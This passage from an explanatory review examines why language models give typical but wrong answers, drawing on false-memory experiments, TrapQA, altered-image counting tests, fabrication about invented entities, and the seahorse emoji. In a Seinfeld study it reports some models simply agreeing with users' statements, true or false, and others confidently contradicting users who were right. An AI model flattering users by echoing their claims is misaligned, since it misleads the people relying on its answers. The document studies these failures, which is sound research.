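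When the experimenters deleted the summary and kept the attention records, Qwen3.5-4B again accepted no lures, but it now missed 29% of the studied words. Falcon-H1-7B accepted 60% of lures and 56% of unrelated words. These similar rates suggest a bias towards answering "yes", as with Qwen2 7B.

Models relying on the summary also confused parts of words. After a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", they tended to accept "sunlight", but they seldom accepted a new compound when only one of its parts had appeared. This resembles the recombined pairs in the fan experiment, where both halves were familiar and only the combination was new.

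Deleting half of a model's memory puts it in a condition that never occurs in normal use, and Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that this may cause some of the errors. To check, they combined the attention records from one prompt with the summary from another, so that neither was empty, but they did this for facts and the language of the answer, not for lures. The low rates of false recognition for unrelated words are better evidence that the models were not just confused. The number of lists is less impressive than it sounds, because the experimenters made 100 at a time from Roediger and McDermott's material, and many must share the same critical lure.

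### From the prompt to the training data

When a short text is in the prompt, association only weakly influences current models, because they can check the words. This is some evidence that a model won't add a plausible but absent clause when summarising a two-page contract, though summarising a document is harder than recognising a single word.

A closed-book question removes that safeguard. Like the recurrent state, the model's weights have a fixed size and have absorbed far more text than they could store word for word. If the weights also behaved like the recurrent state, closed-book answers would drift towards the typical answer, as the hybrid models drifted towards "sleep" when they had only a summary.

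But the likeness between a recurrent state and a model's weights may be limited. A recurrent state that has processed a list once could not supply a single item on request, while models answer many closed-book questions correctly, so their weights must preserve much specific information. Training can also repeat a fact thousands of times. And recognising that a word appeared differs from judging whether a claim is true. "Istanbul" appears near "Turkey" in many documents, and a model could retain that association perfectly and still correctly name Ankara as the capital.

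*The Price of Meaning* includes one closed-book result, in which Qwen2.5-7B answered fewer factual questions correctly as the amount of similar material in Wikipedia increased. This fits the idea that related facts interfere with one another, but the study counted only correct answers, so we can't tell whether the wrong ones were mostly the same typical answer or hundreds of different ones.

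## Does a typical answer displace the true one when the model has the facts?

Sometimes it does. Models often choose a wrong answer even though they get the relevant facts right when asked about them separately. It is harder to show that the wrong answer was the typical one. The best evidence comes from altered pictures, such as a dog with five legs, where most wrong answers give the usual number.

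### Choosing between two scientists

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* introduces TrapQA, a set of questions with two options each. Most of them ask the model to identify a scientist. One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who delivered the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, who works on string theory. All the facts fit both men except the last, which rules out Einstein.

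To find such pairs, the researchers collected profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, removed the names, and used an embedding model to identify the most similar ones. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that fit both scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. After the researchers removed faulty questions, 2,925 remained.

They asked each question in two ways. In the names-only version, the prompt gave only the description and the two names, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. In the other version, the prompt also included both scientists' profiles. They tested four models at two settings each, with more reasoning before the answer at the higher setting.

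| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, with profiles | Share of names-only errors made despite knowing both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90% | 0.17% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 3.38% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.50% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.15% | 0% | 80% |
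| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26% | 0% | 53% |

The errors almost disappeared when the profiles were in the prompt. The models could therefore understand the questions, including the word "never", but had trouble using what they had learned in training. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, but it made little difference to GPT-5.2 and did not help Gemini. Gemini's error rates may have been low partly because it wrote the questions. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

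### Did the models know the facts?

The researchers also asked about the decisive fact directly, once for each scientist, in separate conversations. In the example, they asked whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. The last column of the table gives the share of names-only errors for which the model answered both direct questions correctly.

That share runs from 36% to 80%, so missing facts can't explain all the errors. Having the facts still helped, but it helped some models much more than others. GPT-5.2 at the higher setting chose the wrong scientist on 6% of the questions where it had both facts and on 37% of the rest. For DeepSeek without reasoning, the rates were 34% and 41%.

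Since the direct questions have yes-or-no answers, a model could get both right by luck. But a model that guessed each answer blindly would get both wrong as often as both right, even if it favoured "yes". DeepSeek without reasoning made 600 errors on questions where it got both facts right and only 21 where it got both wrong, so luck can account for only a small part of the 600.

A better objection is that the direct questions cover only the last fact in the description. A model might know that Witten never won the Nobel Prize but doubt that he gave the Gibbs Lecture, and choose Einstein for that reason. The profiles would remove this doubt too, so the sharp drop in errors doesn't rule out this explanation.

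Errors also depended on which fact a model got wrong. If it wrongly treats Einstein as never having won the Nobel Prize, both he and Witten seem to fit the description, but if it wrongly treats Witten as a winner, neither does. Among questions where a model got exactly one fact right, errors were more common with the mistake about Einstein's side of the pair at all eight settings, although the difference was under two percentage points for Claude at the higher setting. Recalling the fact that rules out the wrong person seems to matter more than recalling the fact that shows the right person fits.

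A further 1,500 questions covered athletes, musicians and buildings. GPT-5.2 answered 88.6% of them correctly and did worst on buildings, at 82.6%. It knew both facts for 85% of the questions in each group. It therefore makes these mistakes on subjects other than scientists, but the study doesn't report how many of the new errors it made despite knowing the facts.

### A theorem about shortcuts

The study explains such errors with a theorem and illustrates it with a different kind of question. Someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

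In the theorem, a model answers by picking out a cue in the prompt and then applying the kind of reasoning that usually goes with it. "50 metres" goes with choosing how to travel, and suggests walking. "Car wash" goes with what has to be at the car wash, and suggests driving. If w stands for the wrong answer and r for the right one, the odds of a wrong answer are roughly

P(w) / P(r) ≈ (k_w / k_r) × (t_w / t_r) × (c_w / c_r)

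Here k is how common the cue is in the training text, t is the share of its appearances that go with that kind of reasoning, and c is the probability that the reasoning produces its usual answer.

Suppose the training text mentions short distances six times as often as car washes. Suppose 60% of the mentions of short distances concern choosing how to travel, 40% of the mentions of car washes concern getting the car there, and each line of reasoning produces its answer 90% of the time. The odds of the model recommending walking over driving are then 6 × (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.9 / 0.9) = 9, so it recommends walking with a probability of about 90%, if we ignore any other answers.

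These odds depend on the strong assumption that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two cues. If it did, the result could easily reverse. Suppose the words "I want to go to a car wash" multiplied the odds of the right line of reasoning over the wrong one by 20. The odds of the wrong one would then fall from 9 to 0.45, and the model would recommend driving about 69% of the time. The theorem therefore leaves out much of what a language model does when it processes a question.

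The study also gives a weaker version, in which the prompt can raise or lower the weight of each line of reasoning by a factor of at most B. The wrong line is then guaranteed to keep the greater weight only if it originally outweighed the right one by a factor of more than B². If it started with 9 times the weight, B must be less than 3. Nobody knows what B is for a real model, or whether it has a useful limit.

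The names-only results don't test the assumption directly. If the prompt never changed the balance between Einstein and Witten, a model would choose the same man whether the description ended with "never received the Nobel Prize" or "received the Nobel Prize". Asking about each pair both ways would show how often models do this, but TrapQA has only one question per pair. The study also did not measure how often the relevant associations occur in the models' training data. Its theorem shows how a common association could displace a known fact, but not how often it does.

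### Famous names were not the problem

If models simply favored the name that appears more often, they would tend to choose the more famous scientist. The researchers tested this by scoring each scientist's fame from the length of their Wikipedia page, its views from 2020 to 2025 and its number of external links. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.30% of the questions.

At all eight settings, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the lower setting chose the wrong scientist 17.40% of the time on these questions and 34.19% of the time on the others. For GPT-5.2 at the higher setting, the rates were 8.20% and 13.52%. Models also made fewer errors when at least one of the two scientists was among the most famous 1%.

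Fame probably makes the decisive fact easier to recall. A model has to recall that Einstein won the Nobel Prize to reject him, which is one of the best-known facts about any scientist, whereas rejecting an obscure chemist may require recalling which university he attended. Better recall for famous people could hide a real bias toward their names.

However, there is some evidence against such an attraction. When a model got exactly one of the two facts right, its own answers didn't determine which scientist to choose, so a preference for famous names should have affected the choice more. Yet in those cases, models chose the more famous scientist only 45% to 50% of the time.

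A typical answer is therefore different from a popular one, as in the presidents experiment, where people accepted Hamilton much more often than Franklin. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests that associations between particular people and particular awards, institutions or jobs mislead models. But it doesn't measure those associations, so it can't identify beforehand which of two scientists is the typical answer.

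### Everyday choices

TrapQA also contains 500 everyday questions like the one about the car wash. The researchers selected strong associations from *Small World of Words*, which records what people associate with more than 12,000 English words, the same kind of data Deese used. GPT then wrote scenarios in which following the association would be a mistake, and Claude proofread the questions.

In one scenario, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over. In another, a payroll office only scans receipts, while a toll agency needs the original for a refund. The user should give payroll a copy, but at least one model recommended giving it the original.

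DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning got 36.4% of the questions wrong, compared with 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8.8% for GPT-5.2 and 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 211 of the 500 questions, at least one of the four models answered incorrectly. The scenarios state or imply everything needed for the right answer, so these errors can't come from obscure facts missing from the training data.

The role of the associations is less certain. Deese found that lists with stronger associations produced more false memories, but the TrapQA study doesn't report whether stronger associations produced more errors, and it has no matched versions of the questions without the tempting association. Some scenarios may simply be hard to work out. At least one model missed 59% of the questions about testing a machine but only 12% of those about scanning a label attached to an object, although the researchers built a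 tempting wrong answer into both.

Another limitation of both parts of TrapQA is that each question has only two options, so nearly every error on a question has to be the same wrong answer. If the options are Witten and Einstein, a model that doesn't choose Witten chooses Einstein. Asked an open question, the same model might have said Einstein every time, or Fermi on one try and Feynman on the next.

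The same problem affects comparisons between models. All eight settings missed the same ten scientist questions, which the researchers interpret as evidence that different models learn the same shortcuts. But a two-option question has only one wrong answer, so models that miss it always agree. The ten questions might just be difficult, or the answer key might be wrong for some of them.

### Who took the lie detector test?

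Open questions show which wrong answers a model produces by itself. In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It* (2026), the blogger shubhamg asked Claude models about an episode of the American sitcom *Seinfeld*. Jerry is dating a police officer and won't admit to her that he watches the soap opera *Melrose Place*, so she has him take a lie detector test. His friend George, the show's habitual liar, advises him but doesn't take the test. The question is therefore a conflict item, because the true answer is Jerry and the typical one is George.

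The study began when shubhamg sent Claude Opus 4.8 a message that was full of typos but correctly said that Jerry was the one hiding his taste for soap operas. The model replied that it was George, invented a police officer called Gwen for him to date, and said that Jerry gave the advice.

Before collecting data, shubhamg published a plan with predictions and a fixed set of questions, though many of the later tests went beyond it. These are the numbers of wrong answers for a plain question about who took the test, and for the original message:

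| Model | Plain question | Original message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 180 | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 of 90 | 2 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Opus 4.8 clearly had access to the fact, since it almost always answered the plain question correctly. Yet in 19 of 30 tries, it wrongly corrected a user who had the right character, saying it was George. Opus 5 did this only twice, but it made seven errors on the plain question, more than Opus 4.8, and six of them came at its lowest reasoning setting. Newer versions have since replaced both models.

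The two columns differ in more than spelling. The plain question asks for a name, while the original message supplies the right name and asks the model to confirm the story. To isolate the effect of spelling, shubhamg corrected only the typos in the original message. In this comparison, the models also received the standing instructions from Anthropic's chat app. Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected the user in 14 of 30 tries with the typos and 5 of 30 without them. Bad spelling made the mistake more likely, but even without typos the model made it more often than with the plain question.

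The original message is a poor test of knowledge because a model can pass it by agreeing with the user. Sonnet 4.6 apparently did so, since it never contradicted the user but was wrong every time it had to supply a name itself. Haiku 4.5 made no errors on the plain question, but only because it declined to answer all 36 times.

The wrong answers didn't always name George. When asked plainly, Sonnet 4.6 named him 20 times and Elaine 16 times, usually choosing George with more reasoning and Elaine with none. When Sonnet 5 wrongly corrected the user, it named Elaine or Kramer, never George. Elaine and Kramer are also main characters in *Seinfeld*, so they are the right type of answer, but George's reputation as a liar doesn't explain why the models named them.

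The study's original scoring program, which looked only for Jerry and George, also missed these answers. It marked 12 of 13 from Sonnet 5 as correct because they mentioned Jerry while rejecting him. By then shubhamg had stopped relying on the program because it had marked correct answers as wrong in earlier tests. Instead, Claude models read most of the responses individually, and shubhamg checked some of their verdicts.

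### Other facts from fiction and history

The *Seinfeld* question exaggerates how often this happens. It was included in the study because Opus 4.8 had already got it wrong, so a high error rate for that model was to be expected. When shubhamg tried eight conflict items on three models, Opus 4.8 made the mistake of correcting a user who was right 6 times in 40 tries. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, did so once, and Fable 5 never did. The two Opus models also accepted false statements from the user 11 times in 80. All 18 failures came from three sitcom questions.

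Fifteen new questions about television, film and literature produced only one clear case of a model giving the typical answer instead of the true one, and in that case the model was agreeing with a false statement. The models were especially reliable about who killed whom in famous stories. Five questions about real people, written to tempt models into confusing accusers with the accused, produced no such mistakes. In another comparison, careless phrasing raised the error rate on the *Seinfeld* question from one in eight to five in eight, but the models made no errors on five better-known facts with either phrasing.

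Another failure had a different cause. In the sitcom *Arrested Development*, a boy burns down the family's banana stand with the approval of his father, Michael. In 11 of 16 replies, the model contradicted a user who described this correctly and answered that Michael had acted alone. That answer matches the best-known account of the scene, Michael's famous line claiming that he burned the stand down, so explaining the error doesn't require a general expectation about him.

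The plan included eight control questions whose true answers were also the typical ones. One prediction was that models would do at least 15 percentage points worse on the conflict items than on these controls, but shubhamg never ran the comparison. The results for the conflict items alone don't favor the prediction, since all three models answered seven of those eight items perfectly when asked plainly. A typical answer may have an advantage when a user's message is confusing and the model remembers the scene poorly, but these results give no reason to expect it to displace most facts that a model can recall.

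### Counting the legs on an altered animal

Experimenters can show a model both an altered picture and the original, a comparison the fiction study lacked. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed models pictures of familiar things with one detail changed and asked them to count, for example, the stripes on a four-striped Adidas logo or the legs on a three-legged chicken.

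Five models counted correctly in every unaltered picture. On the altered pictures, which included animals, flags, chessboards and optical illusions, they were right an average of 17.05% of the time and gave the usual answer 75.70% of the time. When they miscounted an animal's legs, 94.14% of their wrong answers were the usual number.

The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which answered 30.72% of the questions correctly and gave the usual answer to 57.36%. Newer models have since superseded all six.

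The 94% figure is less impressive than it looks because each altered animal had one extra leg, so a model that overlooked a leg would also give the usual number. Counting is generally difficult for these models, and some of the other pictures, such as a Go board with an extra line, required counting to about 20.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems by keeping most of the numbers small and making some of the changes larger. Their 554 pairs of pictures include a giraffe with five heads and a car with six wheels. Each question offered four numbers, including the true one and the usual one. Across 16 models, accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right.

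On the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number in 39.1% of all answers and another wrong number in 11.4%, so the usual number accounts for 77% of the errors. If the models had picked among the three wrong options at random, it would account for about 33%.

The models also gave the usual number when it wasn't offered as an option. When they completed a sentence with a number of their own, they were right 46.8% of the time and gave the usual number 39.3% of the time. About 74% of their errors were therefore a number that an experimenter could have predicted.

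Alzahrani and colleagues showed each of the same pictures to 25 people for a few seconds, and the majority answer was right for 97.5% of the altered pictures. Individuals probably did somewhat worse, since a majority vote hides occasional mistakes, but the pictures were evidently clear enough to count from.

### Was the right number available to the model?

A model might give the usual number because it can't detect the change. Vo and colleagues tested this in a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, by training a simple classifier on the output of its image-processing part. The classifier could tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones 95.26% of the time, but the complete model still answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

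The classifier learned from thousands of examples to detect a single feature. Its success shows that the model contained information about the picture's extra leg, but the model may not have been able to use that information when answering an ordinary question.

Attempts to make models use the information they have helped only modestly. Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some pictures were altered and told them to count only what they saw, which raised average accuracy on the altered pictures from 49.5% to 53.8%. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted helped by the same amount, apparently because it made the animal or object harder to recognise. More reasoning added 3.8 points for the four models they tested, and increasing models' attention to the altered part of the picture added 3.3 points. Each change recovered only about a tenth of the 42-point loss. Part of the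 remaining loss could come from a real failure to see the alteration.

The expectation that a dog has four legs is also unusually strong, because almost every dog does. Few facts about a person's life are so predictable. A model that doesn't know an engraver's birthplace has a much weaker basis for guessing Lisbon, even if it knows the engraver was Portuguese.

A pattern that appears only in the input can also mislead a model. Vo and colleagues made grids in which the number of circles or tally marks increased regularly towards the centre, then changed the number in one cell. When models miscounted that cell, 56.02% of their wrong answers were the number that fit the pattern. The researchers had invented the grids, so the models had no earlier knowledge of them, and the expectation came from the other cells, as it comes from the words in a DRM list.

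Models were also more likely to fill in something missing than to overlook something extra. In the *CounterCount* pictures, they gave the usual number 64–67% of the time when the experimenters had removed a part, such as one of an animal's four legs, and 22–36% when they had added a part. People who falsely remembered books in the professor's office also filled in something missing.

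## What does a model supply when it has no fact to report?

A model with no fact to report often supplies an answer of the right type, such as a country for a landmark or a person's name for a chief executive. There is much less evidence that it picks the most typical answer of that type. The main study of this question recorded whether models answered and whether their answers were plausible, but not how often they repeated an answer.

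### Questions about things that don't exist

The simplest way to make sure a model lacks a fact is to ask about something invented. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with SyntHal, a set of questions covering 15 relations. A relation is a kind of fact that connects a subject to an answer, such as a company to its chief executive or a star to its constellation. For each relation, the researchers combined parts of names into 200 invented subjects and asked the same question about each one, such as "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" or "Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems?"

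A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata flagged only 5 of the 3,000 questions, all about superheroes. The search would miss real people who have no page on either site. One question is about the father of Emily Brown, a name many people share, but a model with no other information should still decline to answer.

The researchers put each question once to four small open models from 2024, telling them to answer "with a single short phrase". Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each reply as a refusal or a specific answer, and the researchers calculated

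fabrication rate = specific answers / (specific answers + refusals)

They also counted hedged guesses ("I am not sure, but his name might be John") as specific answers, although such guesses are not fabrications. These replies were probably rare because the models were told to be brief. *PhantomBench* (2026), a newer test that uses non-existent terms, has finer categories that distinguish between admitting ignorance, assuming a spelling mistake, and giving details as if the term were real.

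Lu and colleagues repeated the SyntHal questions without the instruction to be brief, and again with an instruction to answer only if the model knew the answer and otherwise reply "I don't know". These are the average fabrication rates:

| Model | Short phrase | No instruction | Told to admit ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
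| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

Qwen answered most of the questions when the instructions required it to be brief and none when they allowed it to admit ignorance. The study doesn't report whether this permission also made models decline questions they could have answered correctly, which would make the permission less useful in practice.

Size alone did not prevent the problem. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave specific answers to 68% of the questions. Training as an assistant may have helped, since the Llama model gave specific answers to 66.5% of them before that training and 20.5% afterwards.

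### What it means for a relation to be linear

Fabrication rates also differed between relations. Lu and colleagues suggest that for some relations, one simple rule leads from any subject to its answer, and a model can apply that rule even to a subject that doesn't exist. Other relations have no such rule, so the model needs a separate memory of each answer, and refusing is easier when it has none.

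To measure this, they used real pairs of subjects and answers, such as a landmark and its country. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a vector. The researchers took the subject's vector s from a middle layer and the answer's vector o from a late one. They then looked for a single formula that would turn every subject in the relation into its answer:

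ô = W s + b

Here ô is the predicted answer, W is a grid of numbers that mixes the entries of s, and b is a fixed vector added at the end. This is an affine map. A relation is highly linear if one choice of W and b works well for all its pairs.

The researchers fitted W and b on three-quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest, using cosine similarity:

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

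The score is the increase in similarity to the true answer, compared with leaving the subject's vector unchanged. A rise from 0.02 to 0.96, for example, would give a score of 0.94. In the study, the relation between a landmark and its country scores 0.94, a star and its constellation 0.92, and a company and its chief executive only 0.62.

In all four models, relations that were more linear had higher fabrication rates, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. Each correlation is based on only 15 relations, so its exact size is uncertain. Gemma's, for example, was 0.66, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.95. Every correlation stayed positive when the researchers left out any one relation.

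When models answered questions about real subjects, they were more often correct if the relation was linear. The structure that may help a model learn where real landmarks are could therefore also make it answer when asked where Tedoso Hall is.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Lu and colleagues did not alter the models' internal vectors to see whether the answers changed, or apply the fitted formula to the invented subjects. Also, if all countries have similar vectors, a formula that ignored the landmark and always predicted an "average country" could score well.

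Another check in the study partly answers this objection. The researchers fitted a similar formula to predict the first token of the model's answer and tested it on facts the model got right. The formula's prediction matched the model's first token 53–56% of the time, compared with about 20% for always choosing the most common token. So the formula does use information about the subject when the model has the fact.

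### Plausible answers about real subjects

The same four models also answered questions about real people, places and products. Across 15 relations, they gave 13,960 answers that didn't match the recorded answer. Gemini judged 80.9% of these to be plausible, meaning that they were at least the right kind of thing. For example, "France" is a plausible answer to a question about a landmark's country, even if the landmark is in Spain. When asked for a position in a sport, one model gave an executive job title at the publisher Condé Nast, which is not plausible.

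The share of plausible answers ranged from 78.5% to 84.9% across the models. It was higher for more linear relations, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.82. Some answers counted as wrong may have been right, because a person can have more than one occupation and a company can change its chief executive. People who checked 120 of the correctness verdicts agreed with 83% of them.

The definition of "plausible" probably contributed to the correlation. Gemini had to reject any answer that named a person or thing that doesn't exist. When asked for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, one model answered "Salomon Menuhin", which counted as implausible because no publicly known person has that name. Yet the surname is right, and most readers would accept the answer. A model can easily invent a father or a chief executive but hardly ever invents a country, so this rule lowers the scores of relations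 such as fathers, which are also among the less linear ones.

It also means the 80.9% figure leaves out some of the most convincing fabrications. "Salomon Menuhin" is harder for a reader to catch than a real name from the wrong century.

### Plausible is not the same as typical

One model placed Tedoso Hall in the United States. A model gave "Golan Vekstein" as the chief executive of Dalete Systems. Both answers are of the right type, but only "United States" could be typical in the sense a lure requires, which is that an experimenter could have written it down before asking the question.

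The invented name may still reflect a pattern. "Golan" is an Israeli given name, and "Dalete" resembles *dalet*, a letter of the Hebrew alphabet, so the model may have generated a name to fit the company. A single answer isn't enough to establish this. If the model did do this, an experimenter might be able to predict the kind of name a model would invent, but not the exact name.

The answer for Tedoso Hall doesn't establish clustering either. One test would be to count how many of the 200 invented landmarks each model placed in the United States, but Lu and colleagues don't report these counts. If a model placed 150 there, its fabrications would clearly cluster on one answer, whereas 30 there and the rest spread over 40 countries would show only that it gave the right type of answer. Even a large count would need to be compared with how often real landmarks in the training text are American.

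Their formula does suggest how clustering could arise. With their fitting method, b always equals ō − W s̄, where s̄ and ō are the averages of the subjects and answers used for fitting. Putting this into the formula gives

ô = ō + W (s − s̄)

If an invented landmark's vector is close to the average landmark's, the last term is near zero and the prediction is close to the average answer. Common answers contribute most to that average. If a third of the landmarks used for fitting were American, the United States would have a third of the weight in the average and might well be the country nearest to the prediction.

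But names usually contain clues. "Hall" may suggest an English-speaking country, and a French-sounding name for an invented landmark would shift the prediction to another country. If the models use something like this formula, their answers should cluster on the most common country when names carry few clues and spread out when names carry many. Nobody has shown this pattern, and the study's results cover only how well the formula fits real subjects.

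### Does a dominant answer make models more willing to guess?

In an appendix that comes closer to the question of typical answers, Lu and colleagues examined the recorded answers for the real subjects in each relation. They wanted to know whether linear relations produce more fabrications simply because they have fewer possible answers. There are only seven continents, for example, but thousands of universities.

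One of their measures was the effective number of answers, which takes account of how common each one is:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of subjects with answer i. Four equally common answers give an effective number of 4. If one answer accounts for 70% of subjects and three others for 10% each, the effective number falls to about 2.6.

This measure and overall differences between the models together accounted for 61% of the variation in fabrication rates. Adding linearity raised the figure to only 65%, and the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Linearity remained a significant predictor with each of the five other controls, so it may still matter, but a small set of likely answers could explain much of its apparent effect.

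The researchers also measured the share of subjects that had the most common answer. This share is closer to what "typical answer" means, but it was a poorer predictor of guessing. Together with differences between models, it accounted for 52% of the variation. If models guessed mainly because one answer stood out, the share should have been a better predictor.

That is weak evidence against the stronger claim. The shares come from a collection of facts that may not resemble the models' training data, and the analysis covers whether a model answered, not which answer it chose. A model could answer for some other reason and still pick the most common option.

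### The seahorse emoji

Emoji make a convenient test because anyone can look up the complete set. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a dolphin, a whale, a shark, an octopus, a squid, a crab, a lobster, a shrimp, a seal and a jellyfish, but no seahorse. The Unicode Consortium declined a proposal for one in 2018, according to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026). Version 18.0 added 19 emoji in September 2026, including a pickle and a lighthouse but no seahorse (Broni, 2026, *What's New In Unicode 18.0*). Like "sleep" in a DRM list, the seahorse is absent but fits with all the items around it.

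In 2025, several leading models answered that a seahorse emoji existed. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 replied "Yes, there is a seahorse emoji!", printed a unicorn, and then corrected itself. ChatGPT produced long strings of other emoji and repeatedly corrected itself. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that GPT-5 and Claude struggled, while Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly.

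Theia Vogel (2025), in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, investigated the failure with a method called the logit lens. To choose a token, a model normally takes the vector h from its final layer and compares it with a vector uₜ for each token t in its vocabulary:

score of t = uₜ · h

The model converts these scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to vectors from earlier layers to show which tokens would be most probable if the model stopped there.

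Vogel's readout suggested that the model had built a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji" before it reached the output step. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes a similar explanation by Brian Huang. For an animal that has an emoji, such a combination leads to the right token. No token matches a seahorse, but the output step still has to give some token the highest score, so the model produces a similar emoji, such as a fish or a horse. The wrong emoji then becomes part of the text the model is continuing, which often leads it to apologise and try again.

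Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, argues that this isn't a hallucination in the ordinary sense, because the model represents the right thing but can't print it. That fairly describes the unicorn, but the "Yes" before it is a fabrication. The logit lens also explains the "Yes" less well than the unicorn, because a model already set to print a seahorse would represent one whatever the reason for its mistake.

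### How later models answer

Models released in 2026 mostly get the question right. *is there a seahorse emoji* records answers from Opper's AI Roundtable, a website feature where several models answer a question and respond to one another. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all answered that there was no such emoji, while the older GPT-5 repeatedly answered that there was. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, answered "no" in one of Opper's discussions and "yes" in another.

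These are single conversations in which models could influence each other, so they don't give reliable error rates, but they do show what a model adds once it has accepted the lure. In another Opper discussion, GPT-5 gave the seahorse emoji the mosquito's code point, U+1F99F, and its year, 2018. In Opper's *is there such thing as a seahorse emoji*, Kimi K2.5 gave it the seal's code point. These details were real but belonged to the wrong animal, much as "France" is a real country but the wrong one for a landmark in Spain.

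Opper's leading question, *what color is the seahorse emoji*, falsely implies that the emoji exists, and some newer models accepted this. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 rejected the assumption, but Gemini 3.5 Flash described a "vibrant orange" seahorse approved in 2021, and Grok 4.3 answered that it was blue with yellow accents. An experimenter could have predicted that some models would accept that the emoji exists, but would have had more trouble predicting the colours they gave it.

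### Did models pick up the mistake from people?

Many people also falsely remember a seahorse emoji, and some of them have written about it online. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes Vogel, who offers two explanations for the models' answer. The models may have learned the claim from people who believed it, or they may have generalised from the many other sea creatures in Unicode.

If a model generalises, it is filling a gap with what usually belongs in the set, so it should be prone to include other missing animals too. If it is instead repeating a claim from its training text, the seahorse is weak evidence of what a model does when it has no fact to report.

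The dates are slight evidence for generalisation. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* traces the wider discussion of the false memory to October 2024 and the first known post about ChatGPT's confusion to October 8 of that year. Developers collect training text well before they release a model, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have learned the mistake from that discussion, though it could have learned it from earlier posts that attracted less attention.

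A seahorse emoji may have existed as early as 1988. Matt Sephton (2026), in *Long time no sea*, found one in the manual for a Toshiba word processor from that year, where it replaces the dragon among the zodiac animals. The machine is too obscure to explain many people's memories of the emoji, and a model that claims Apple and Google support it is still wrong.

The two explanations can also both be true. People may have generalised from the other sea creatures and written down the result, which models then learned. One could still predict the models' mistake from the typical answer, even though the models were only repeating what people had written.

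Publicity has since made the question less useful. Gemini's correct answer in heise's test mentioned that other AI models make the mistake, and Claude Fable 5 attributed people's memories to the Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share. A newer model may have learned the correction for this one emoji without getting better at noticing other gaps.

Less famous gaps would make a fairer test. Before September 2026, for example, Unicode had emoji for a castle, a church and a factory but not for a lighthouse. An experimenter could have asked whether a lighthouse emoji existed and, for comparison, asked the same about a carburettor, which also has no emoji but fits no familiar group. A model that answered "yes" only for the lighthouse would probably be generalising from the other buildings, while one that answered "yes" for both might just tend to agree.

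## Why would training make fabrications typical?

Training rewards a model for predicting text. When a model hasn't learned a particular fact, the typical answer is often its best prediction, so it can learn to guess that answer even if every sentence it trains on is true. In a controlled experiment, small models guessed this way about people who never appeared in their training text. It is harder to tell how much this explains about current large models, which have learned far more facts and go through further training that can encourage or discourage guessing.

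### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe how a model can state a common fact in place of a rarer one. When two sets of training statements share most of their words but one set is much larger, the model gives the larger set's answer to questions about the smaller one.

The same group's follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), includes six training examples, each a question about where an event took place. The answer is "Dubai" for five of the events and "Istanbul" for the sixth. The model makes the overshadowing error if it answers "Dubai" for the sixth event, even though its training data contained the right answer.

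They measure the effect with a relative rate:

R = HR / RR

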